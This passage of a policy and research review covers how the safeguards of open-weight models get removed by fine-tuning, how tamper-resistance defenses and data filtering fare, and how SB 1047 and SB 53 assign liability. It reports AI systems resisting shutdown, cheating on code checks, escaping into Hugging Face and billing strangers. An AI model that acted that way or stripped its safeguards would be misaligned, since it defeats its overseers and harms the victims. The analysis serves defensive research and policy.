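TAR tries to keep the attacker from making progress on the harmful task. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model for every task. Their method, SEAM, relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and fine-tuning takes a small step the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful examples, g_b the gradient for ordinary ones, and η the size of the adjustment relative to the gradient. A step of harmful fine-tuning then changes the loss on ordinary examples by about

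```
−η · |g_a| · |g_b| · cos(g_a, g_b)
```

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the developer makes the cosine negative, the expression is positive, and each training step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

SEAM minimizes L_ul + α·L_up + β·L_sd, where L_sd is this cosine. L_ul raises the model's error on harmful examples in advance, so the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps L_ul from disrupting it too much. In Wang and colleagues' tests on models with 3 to 8 billion weights, light fine-tuning produced little harmful behavior, and heavy fine-tuning made the models effectively unusable.

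That seems too strong. The formula holds only for small steps near the released weights, and the gradients may no longer conflict further away. An attacker who ruins one copy can also start again from the original file, and loses only the computation used in that attempt. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which includes a self-destructing model in its tests, adds that people who run a model themselves may be able to change its behavior without training it.

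### TamperBench

By 2026 researchers had proposed dozens of defenses, but had tested them with different attacks and measures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of tests on open-weight models. Their main comparison covered 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses, including TAR.

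TamperBench tested nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to represent users who weaken its safeguards by accident. Six used fine-tuning to break the safeguards on purpose, and one altered the model's internal activity while it ran.

TamperBench measured safety with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score means the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer. TamperBench measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and reported the most harmful result from the settings where the MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10 percent of its original value.

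The limit on lost ability makes the test more realistic, because a damaged model may agree to every request but give little useful help. Without the limit, the search for the most harmful settings lowered one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score from 59 percent to 18 percent.

All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. The TAR version of Llama scored 0.12 lower than the undefended version in the worst case, but it got only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent without TAR. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

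Larger models did no better. In a smaller set of tests, the same type of fine-tuning brought a Llama model with 70 billion weights to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. The table gives average harmfulness across the deliberate attacks, except in the last column.

| Defense | Full-strength attacks | Weakened attack, after tuning the defense |
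|---|---|---|
| TAR | From 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, no effect on the other two | From 0.39 to 0.22 on one model |
| Booster | Within 0.04 of the undefended score on two models | From 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another |
| CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended score on two models | Not tested |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or higher on Llama models, which also lost most of their ability | Not tested |

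SDD is a "self-degrading" defense with an aim similar to SEAM's. Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM, so its claims have not yet been checked in the same comparison.

Some defenses held against the weakened attack, which used at most 64 fine-tuning steps and data that was only 2 percent harmful, but the same tuned defenses ended at 0.82 or higher against full-strength fine-tuning. Companies that sell fine-tuning of hosted models can enforce such limits on steps and data, so these defenses may be more useful to them than to developers who publish weights.

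The benchmark covers refusals but not missing knowledge, includes few large models, and doesn't test whether an agent stops at a budget or a deadline. Still, its main result agrees with earlier outside testing. Casper and colleagues found that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while independent testers had confirmed resistance to around several hundred steps at best.

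### Copies with the safeguards removed

People already remove safeguards on a large scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site, from January 2024 to early March 2026, and counts 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models and 8,164 held compressed copies, many of which can run on an ordinary computer. The rest held blends of several models or collections of training data. An AI classifier sorted the repositories, and the counts don't show how many people use them.

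Producers released about 89 original models with safeguards removed each month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the removal appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards. By March, at least 1,055 accounts had published such a model, although 61 percent of them had published only one. For many models, removing safeguards no longer requires knowledge of the model's internals.

The copies make the supply of stripped models hard to cut off. People other than the original producers make most of the copies and store them under separate accounts and on more than one site. One of the largest redistributors, responsible for 936 copies (11 percent of those counted), has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. Hosting sites can make stripped models harder to find, but deleting an original does not delete the versions others have made from it.

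10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classified 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or for writing malware. The others could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and general chatbots were the largest group overall. Many people who want a model without refusals are presumably not planning a crime, but a deployer who wants an agent that won't refuse to send misleading invoices can download the same models.

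### Cost, delay and skill

No safeguard in public weights can be permanent, because anyone who holds the weights can discard them and train a new model. Removing a safeguard therefore never requires more resources than building an equivalent model without it. Henderson and colleagues aimed to make removal require that much, while Tamirisa and colleagues excluded attackers with enough computing to build such a model from the start.

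Current defenses are far below this ceiling. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle. The first person to remove the safeguards can also share the modified model. If removal costs $50 in computing and 1,000 people use the modified model, the cost is five cents per person. A defense that raised the cost of removal to $50,000 would stop most individuals from removing the safeguards themselves, but it would protect the public only until somebody paid that amount and published the modified model.

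That delay could still be valuable because it would give software companies time to fix weaknesses that a new model can find, and banks or email providers time to prepare for the agents people build with it. The largest models already have some protection of this sort. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning and running them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced the framework together.

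But, as Tse and colleagues also recognize, only one of those actors has to share a modified version. Others can then pay to use it without owning the hardware. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to a model it commissioned with the safeguards removed. The model reportedly refuses only 2.2 percent of requests.

Protecting against accidental damage is a more modest goal, and there is some evidence that it can work. In TamperBench, the defense CRL did almost nothing against deliberate attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it reduced the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. This could help the deployer from the first section, who fine-tunes a model on successful sales emails without meaning to weaken its refusals and has no reason to try forty settings to find one that breaks the safeguard.

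Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, an approach a later section covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a result in which this made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning biological knowledge than safeguards added after training did.

The protection also depends on what other developers do. An attacker who finds one model hard to modify can switch to a comparable one, so the practical barrier is the effort needed to modify the easiest adequate model. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistant training in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025. Some developers may have used it without reporting it, but they have little commercial reason to use it, since the known methods tend to make a model less capable and mostly benefit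 people who are not their customers.

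## Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving capabilities out of training

TAR and most of the defenses in TamperBench start with a model that can already do something harmful and are meant to stop people from bringing out that ability. A developer can also remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rate this filtering and audits by people with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models.

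### Filtering the training data

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, mostly web pages, in a stage called pretraining. The collection has too many documents for people to read, so a filter has to use little computing power on each one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove biological knowledge closely related to weapons. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

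The team first used a language model to extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92 percent contained fewer than two, and the program kept them without further checks. It passed the rest to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labeled documents to tell weapons-related biology from other text. A page about hospital hygiene might contain several of the terms, but the classifier would probably keep it. This check used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the language model on the filtered documents.

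In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search had flagged, 8 to 9 percent of the total. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

Always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test gets 46 percent of the questions right. Deep Ignorance therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense, although removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

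### Why missing knowledge is hard to restore

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed from the training data. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier defenses had failed within several hundred.

A model trained to refuse dangerous questions still has the knowledge to answer them, so fine-tuning only has to remove the refusals. A few dozen examples of compliance can be enough, and they need not contain any dangerous facts. If the knowledge was left out of training, an attacker has to supply it.

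Another test supports this explanation. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

Even so, an attacker could easily afford 10,000 steps. An attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 at $4 per processor-hour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a model of this size from scratch takes about 20,000 processor-hours, so an attacker could train for much longer and still use only a small fraction of that.

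Data may be the larger expense. The researchers who created the biology dataset and its tests reported spending over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. But an attacker who has assembled it can share the data or the retrained model.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that it does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each abstract with its question. An agent that can search the web could obtain such passages, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that its user could then find them without the agent. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

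Deep Ignorance tested one subject on small models that had not been trained to hold conversations or act as agents. The team also tried teaching the models false biology, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the real questions.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the overlap with programming

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI applied filtering to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is open-weight and has nearly 3 trillion weights. The filtering targeted hacking, a skill that is harder to separate from useful ones. According to the company's account, summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to break into software kept rising as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks among its reinforcement learning exercises.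 It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested how the removal affected the model's ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The agent received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the agent chose. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model succeeded on 81 percent. The figure for the previous model, Kimi K3, was 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

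The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. One possible reason is that the removal came late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it could keep whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training.

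That cannot be the whole explanation, because K3 had the same original training and solved only a third of the tasks. Most of the rise to 81 percent must have come from later training, which Moonshot had tried to clear of security material. Some of that material may have slipped through, but the overlap between exploiting flaws and ordinary programming probably matters more. To exploit a flaw, as to fix a bug, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, work out where it fails, try something and learn from the error message. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract, so the agent needed skill more than memorized facts.

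A developer could presumably cut hacking ability further by removing more programming data, but programming is a large part of what people want from such a model. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solves 85.7 percent of the tasks, so the removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above DeepSeek's to below it.

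### Can a developer leave out the ability to maximize?

The facts needed for help with a biological weapon appear in a small share of documents, but a user can request a maximizing agent with one sentence, such as "earn as much money as you can", which any model that understands English will understand. To act on it, the agent has to plan, use tools and keep going after a setback, the same abilities it would need to earn $500 and stop. A developer who managed to filter out these abilities would have no agent worth releasing, and the Kimi result suggests that general training would supply most of them anyway.

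To make a bounded agent, the developer has to train tendencies into the weights, such as keeping to a budget, stopping when the job is done or accepting shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering doesn't work for tendencies as it does for facts. They examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can behave badly without precise knowledge. It may even need to know something about bad behavior to avoid it.

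*Alignment Pretraining* supports the last point. Tice and colleagues trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable action. The unacceptable actions included acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. An ordinary model chose them 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate to 31 percent. Keeping that discussion but adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well lowered it to 9 percent, although the added documents made up about 1 percent of the data. In many of them, the AI considers the bad option and rejects it.

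### Do early tendencies survive fine-tuning?

Some evidence suggests that tendencies learned early last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behavior learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behavior learned in pretraining lasts much better. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the advantage persisted after the usual training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The advantage also persisted after later fine-tuning on harmless data.

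Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent this. They also found that adding documents about badly behaved AI in the last 1 percent of pretraining made an ordinary model behave worse, and someone who holds the weights could continue the training in the same way. The scenarios were multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to an agent running a business for a month.

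OpenAI has run the closest test of whether trained restraint survives an attack. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for fifteen traits, including honesty, avoiding unnecessary risk and corrigibility (remaining open to correction by people). They then fine-tuned both this model and a version from before the reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's test scores fell, where higher scores are better.

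| Test | Fall in the earlier version | Fall after training on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trained model kept much more of its good behavior outside medicine, but its medical answers got worse by nearly as much as the earlier version's. This matters for enforcement because a deployer who wants to remove a spending limit would train against that limit directly, just as the medical data was aimed at medical answers. The result is more encouraging for a deployer who fine-tunes a model for another purpose and doesn't want to change its restraint. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They compared the trained model with one that had received no reinforcement learning, so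 any large amount of such training might have had the same effect.

It is also unclear how often models lose restraint by accident. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping the fine-tuning early often avoided it. However, larger models, which people would choose for agents, were more susceptible. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) showed that small, ordinary-looking training sets can produce unrelated behaviors, including resistance to shutdown.

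A deployer who only writes prompts may be unable to override a tendency that fine-tuning can remove. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that some of a model's trained decisions persist despite even legitimate instructions from the company operating it, and that fine-tuning sometimes makes them more resistant to such instructions.

### Training agents to accept shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who tried to train agents directly to have no preference about how long they run. Suppose the money-earning agent can influence whether it runs for one week or two. An ordinary maximizing agent prefers two weeks because it can earn more. Cullen and colleagues' ideal agent prefers one outcome to another only if both take the same time. It would run for each length half the time and earn as much as it could in the time it had. Their reward function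 encourages this by giving less reward when the agent repeats a length it has already chosen.

The trained agents came close to this ideal, but they ran in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards of squares. The method removes one reason for an agent to resist being switched off, but it would leave the goal uncapped, so the agent would still maximize it while running.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes an agent's goal so that it has no incentive to resist updates or shutdown. It tests this in gridworlds and with language models that had to write code passing a set of checks. The models cheated about 90 percent of the time and were nearly always caught. When the prompt gave them the changed goal, they did not try to avoid being shut down for cheating, but whoever deploys a model controls its prompt and can leave that goal out.

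No one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to accept shutdown or stop early and then tried to remove that tendency by fine-tuning, but the tools for one exist. *ShutdownMod* (2026) takes recorded runs of agents on ordinary tasks and inserts a shutdown request at different points. Researchers could use it on an open-weight model before and after a fine-tuning attack.

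The tendency to stop would probably not last long. An attacker needs specialized text to restore a model's knowledge of biology, but to make an agent that never stops, they need only records of agents that kept working, which any goal loop produces. Many deployers would not have to fine-tune the model, since a scaffold can restart it when it stops. A model trained to obey shutdown requests will also keep working if nobody sends one.

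## California's SB 1047 and the case for regulating use instead of development

Training cannot reliably hold a deployer to limits, so some people look to the law. Lawmakers can place duties on the company that develops a model or on whoever uses it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have placed duties on developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some of the bill's opponents wanted the state to regulate use instead.

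### What SB 1047 asked of developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the minimum number of operations, but the $100 million minimum would have risen only with inflation.

Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. They could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

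Critical harms under the bill included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included deaths or losses on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a serious enough crime. This last category applied directly to agents. It would have covered an agent that defrauded people of $500 million, but not the agent from the earlier business trial that billed strangers for $12,350. The bill did not restrict an agent's goal, budget or running time.

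The shutdown duty covered only models and copies "controlled by a developer". A company would have had to be able to stop every copy it ran itself, but not copies that others ran from weights it had published. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut customers off, but only customers renting enough computing to train a covered model, which is far more than one agent needs to run.

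Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become its legally responsible developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A fine-tuner who spent less would have had no obligations, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill. Casper and colleagues estimated that removing safeguards cost tens of dollars, and $50 is 1/200,000 of the bill's threshold.

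| What happens to a covered open-weight model | Who has the developer's duties | Which developer must be able to shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer runs it on the company's own servers | The original developer | The original developer |
| A deployer runs a downloaded copy in a goal loop | The original developer | None |
| Someone spends $50 on fine-tuning to remove its refusals | The original developer | None |
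| A company fine-tunes it above both thresholds | The company | The company, for copies it controls |

The third row is less certain than the others. Read literally, the bill covered fine-tuned copies of a model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That was probably a drafting mistake, since Calvin assumes that a developer could be liable for a copy that a "bad actor" had modified. Liability depended on whether the developer's model had materially enabled the harm. A model did not meet that test if the bad actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

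California's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused injury, death, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

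For publishers of open weights, the hardest requirement was probably the test before release. The developer had to assess the risks from later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. People who hold the weights can strip the known safeguards, so an honest developer would have had to judge the model as if it had none. A company offering the same model through a monitored API could have counted the monitoring in its favor.

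### The objections and the amendments

In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard (2024) compared a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm. If the law makes the maker liable anyway, Howard argued, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will dare to make such tools. He also objected to mandatory shutdowns and compliance costs, and warned that less open development would mean fewer outside experts finding safety problems.

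Howard was writing in April 2024 about an earlier version of the bill. In August, Wiener amended it to meet some of these concerns. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Calvin describes reasonable care as the most common standard in injury law, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements of compliance, dropped a planned new regulator, and made the $10 million fine-tuning threshold permanent, so that no agency could lower it.

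These changes protected small developers from direct liability, but not from losing the models they build on. A startup that adapts a large open-weight model would have had no duties under SB 1047. But if the company that trained the model had decided that publishing it was too legally risky, the startup would have had nothing to adapt. Reasonable care could have reduced that risk, but the company still could not have intervened once other people had the weights.

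### The veto

Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill would have applied strict standards even to basic functions performed by large models. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention open weights.

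Senator Wiener's office replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. But the two complaints are compatible, because a law on use could cover a small model that controls a power station and exempt a large one that summarizes emails. Wiener also replied that, without the bill, the companies building the most powerful models faced only voluntary commitments, which nobody could enforce.

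### SB 53 and the law in December 2026

In September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that its backers gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Under SB 53, leading developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check those disclosures. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that lawmakers meant the act to produce evidence for later rules, since acting too early might lock in bad ones.

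The first accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group said OpenAI had broken the act by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. A violation could have cost it millions of dollars in fines.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and Wiener said Newsom should have signed SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That earlier bill might well have required a report within 72 hours, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation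 from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They tell the public and the authorities more about developers, but they do not stop a deployer from giving an agent an open-ended goal. (The European Union also places duties on model providers, which a later section covers.)

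Congress has worked on drafts that would override some state laws. In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would also bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That wording would apparently still let them regulate use. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

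Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. This power would matter far more for open weights than SB 53 does, because the government could use it before anyone had a copy of the model. But the senators had not published a text, and the report named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as US companies with models advanced enough to be covered.

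### The case for regulating use

*AI safety is not a model property*, an influential essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that a model can't be judged safe or unsafe on its own. It gives the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say only that a deadline is approaching and that the reader should open the attachment. The harmful content is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

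Likewise, an invoice to a real customer can have the same text as one sent to somebody who ordered nothing. If a scaffold prompts a model to write an invoice and supplies a name and an amount, the model may have no information that distinguishes the two cases. The deployer can find out whether the recipient ordered anything, and can also decide how many invoices the agent may send and when it must stop. The deployer also chooses the maximizing goal, so it seems natural to hold the deployer responsible for it.

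Howard had argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that regulating applications lets the law focus on real harms and make "those most responsible directly liable". Much of that law already exists, since fraud, hacking and price-fixing are illegal whether or not the offender uses an AI model. A law on use also applies to agents built on foreign models, models below any size threshold and weights downloaded years ago. For example, California can prosecute a resident who uses a Chinese model to cheat people, even though it cannot control what the model's developer publishes.

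Newsom partly shared this view, since he wanted the law to consider where and how people use a system. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize defenses over punishment. They recommend protecting the places where attackers use a model's output, such as email inboxes, where spam scanners already work fairly well. They also accept that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse, but see no legal way to make them do so.

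### The reply from supporters of duties on developers

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agreed with several of their points but argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. For example, they think developers should train models to refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful however people use them.

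SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against a short list of extreme harms, not to foresee every use. It excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, and harms to which the model had not materially contributed. It also left all other law in force, so a prosecutor could still have charged the deployer.

Supporters have another reason to regulate developers that is specific to open weights. Only the developer can decide whether to publish a model's weights, and no one can reverse that decision later. The context argument shows that a developer cannot train a model to recognize every harmful request, but to decide on publication, the developer only has to judge what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

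The disagreement is mostly about whether a law regulating use would be enough by itself. That depends on whether the authorities can find people who misuse agents and whether the threat of punishment deters them.

### An agent whose deployer has walked away

Suppose a man downloads an open-weight model that someone has already modified to stop refusing requests. He runs it in a loop with the goal of earning as much money as it can, gives it a cryptocurrency wallet and stops monitoring it. Months later, the agent is sending invoices to people who ordered nothing.

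The agent cannot be the defendant because the law doesn't treat a program as a person who can own property or go to prison, but the man is still responsible. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 cites the state's general rule on negligence, which makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Leaving an agent unsupervised with access to money looks more like evidence of carelessness than a defense against liability.

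A fraud charge would be harder to prove, since fraud requires intent to deceive and the operator intended only to make money. Lawmakers could address this by making it an offense to run an agent without a budget, a deadline or a responsible person. A prosecutor would then have to prove only how the operator had set up the agent.

But someone has to notice the agent first. An uncapped goal is a line of text on a private machine, so the authorities would normally learn of it only after it had led to harm. Small losses may attract little attention. The 50 invoices in the business trial averaged $247, an amount some victims would pay and many would ignore. Even a company with staff and monitoring tools can miss what its agents do. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took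 part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Investigators would have to connect the agent to the man. If it used a bank account or a card processor, they could ask the company for its records. They might have little to follow if it paid with digital tokens for a service that didn't require a human's name, as Automaton can. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to that model. That might have shown which model wrote the invoices, but not which of the many people with a copy was running it.

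The deployer, the server and the victims could also easily be in three different countries, and police would need help from each. Countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places. Fraud and hacking are crimes almost everywhere, but failing to set a limit on an agent would at first be a crime only where lawmakers had adopted the new offense. The law best suited to agents that maximize would therefore also be the hardest to enforce across borders.

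Even if the authorities catch someone who uses a model to cause harm, that person may not be able to pay for the damage. SB 1047 was concerned with losses of $500 million or more, which almost no individual could repay. People who can't pay can still be threatened with prison, but imprisoning them doesn't compensate the victims.

Finally, a court case comes after the harm. The attack on Hugging Face was over in days. OpenAI disclosed it on July 21, and California sued almost four months later, on November 16, which is fast for a major lawsuit. OpenAI could at least stop its own agents. The man may no longer be able to stop his when a judge orders him to, particularly if it runs on sealed hardware like the agents of Spore.fun.

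If investigators never identify the agent's operator, the victims will look for someone else to sue. The model's developer is the obvious candidate because it is known and has money, but it didn't choose the goal and may have warned against such uses. SB 1047 would have made it liable only for critical harms that it had failed to take reasonable care to prevent. Whoever removed the model's refusals helped more directly, but had no duties under the bill and may be anonymous. Whoever wrote the scaffold made general software and gave it away. People who knowingly send the agent money to keep it running might be liable, if they can be identified. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we don't currently have a good understanding of how to allocate liability for misuse". The victims of an agent with no traceable owner would probably bear the loss themselves.

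### How much a penalty deters

A simple calculation shows why detection matters so much. Let p be the chance that the law catches and punishes a deployer, F the penalty, and A everything the deployer owns. Since nobody can pay more than they have, the expected penalty is:

```
p · min(F, A)
```

For a deployer who could pay a $1 million penalty, a 20 percent chance of punishment makes the expected penalty $200,000, and a 1 percent chance makes it $10,000. A deployer who cares only about money would launch the agent if it were likely to earn more than the expected penalty.

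The chance can fall this low because someone must notice the harm, investigators must trace it, a court must be able to reach the deployer, and the case must succeed. If each of these four steps works two times out of three when the earlier ones have worked, the overall chance is (2/3)⁴, or about 20 percent. If each works one time out of three, it is (1/3)⁴, or just over 1 percent. If the deployer uses an anonymous wallet and lives abroad, at least two of the steps are much less likely to work.

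Lawmakers could try to compensate for a low chance of being penalized with a larger penalty. If that chance is 1 percent instead of 20 percent, the penalty would have to be $20 million instead of $1 million to deter as strongly. But a deployer who owns $50,000 can lose only $50,000, so at 1 percent the expected penalty is $500 in either case.

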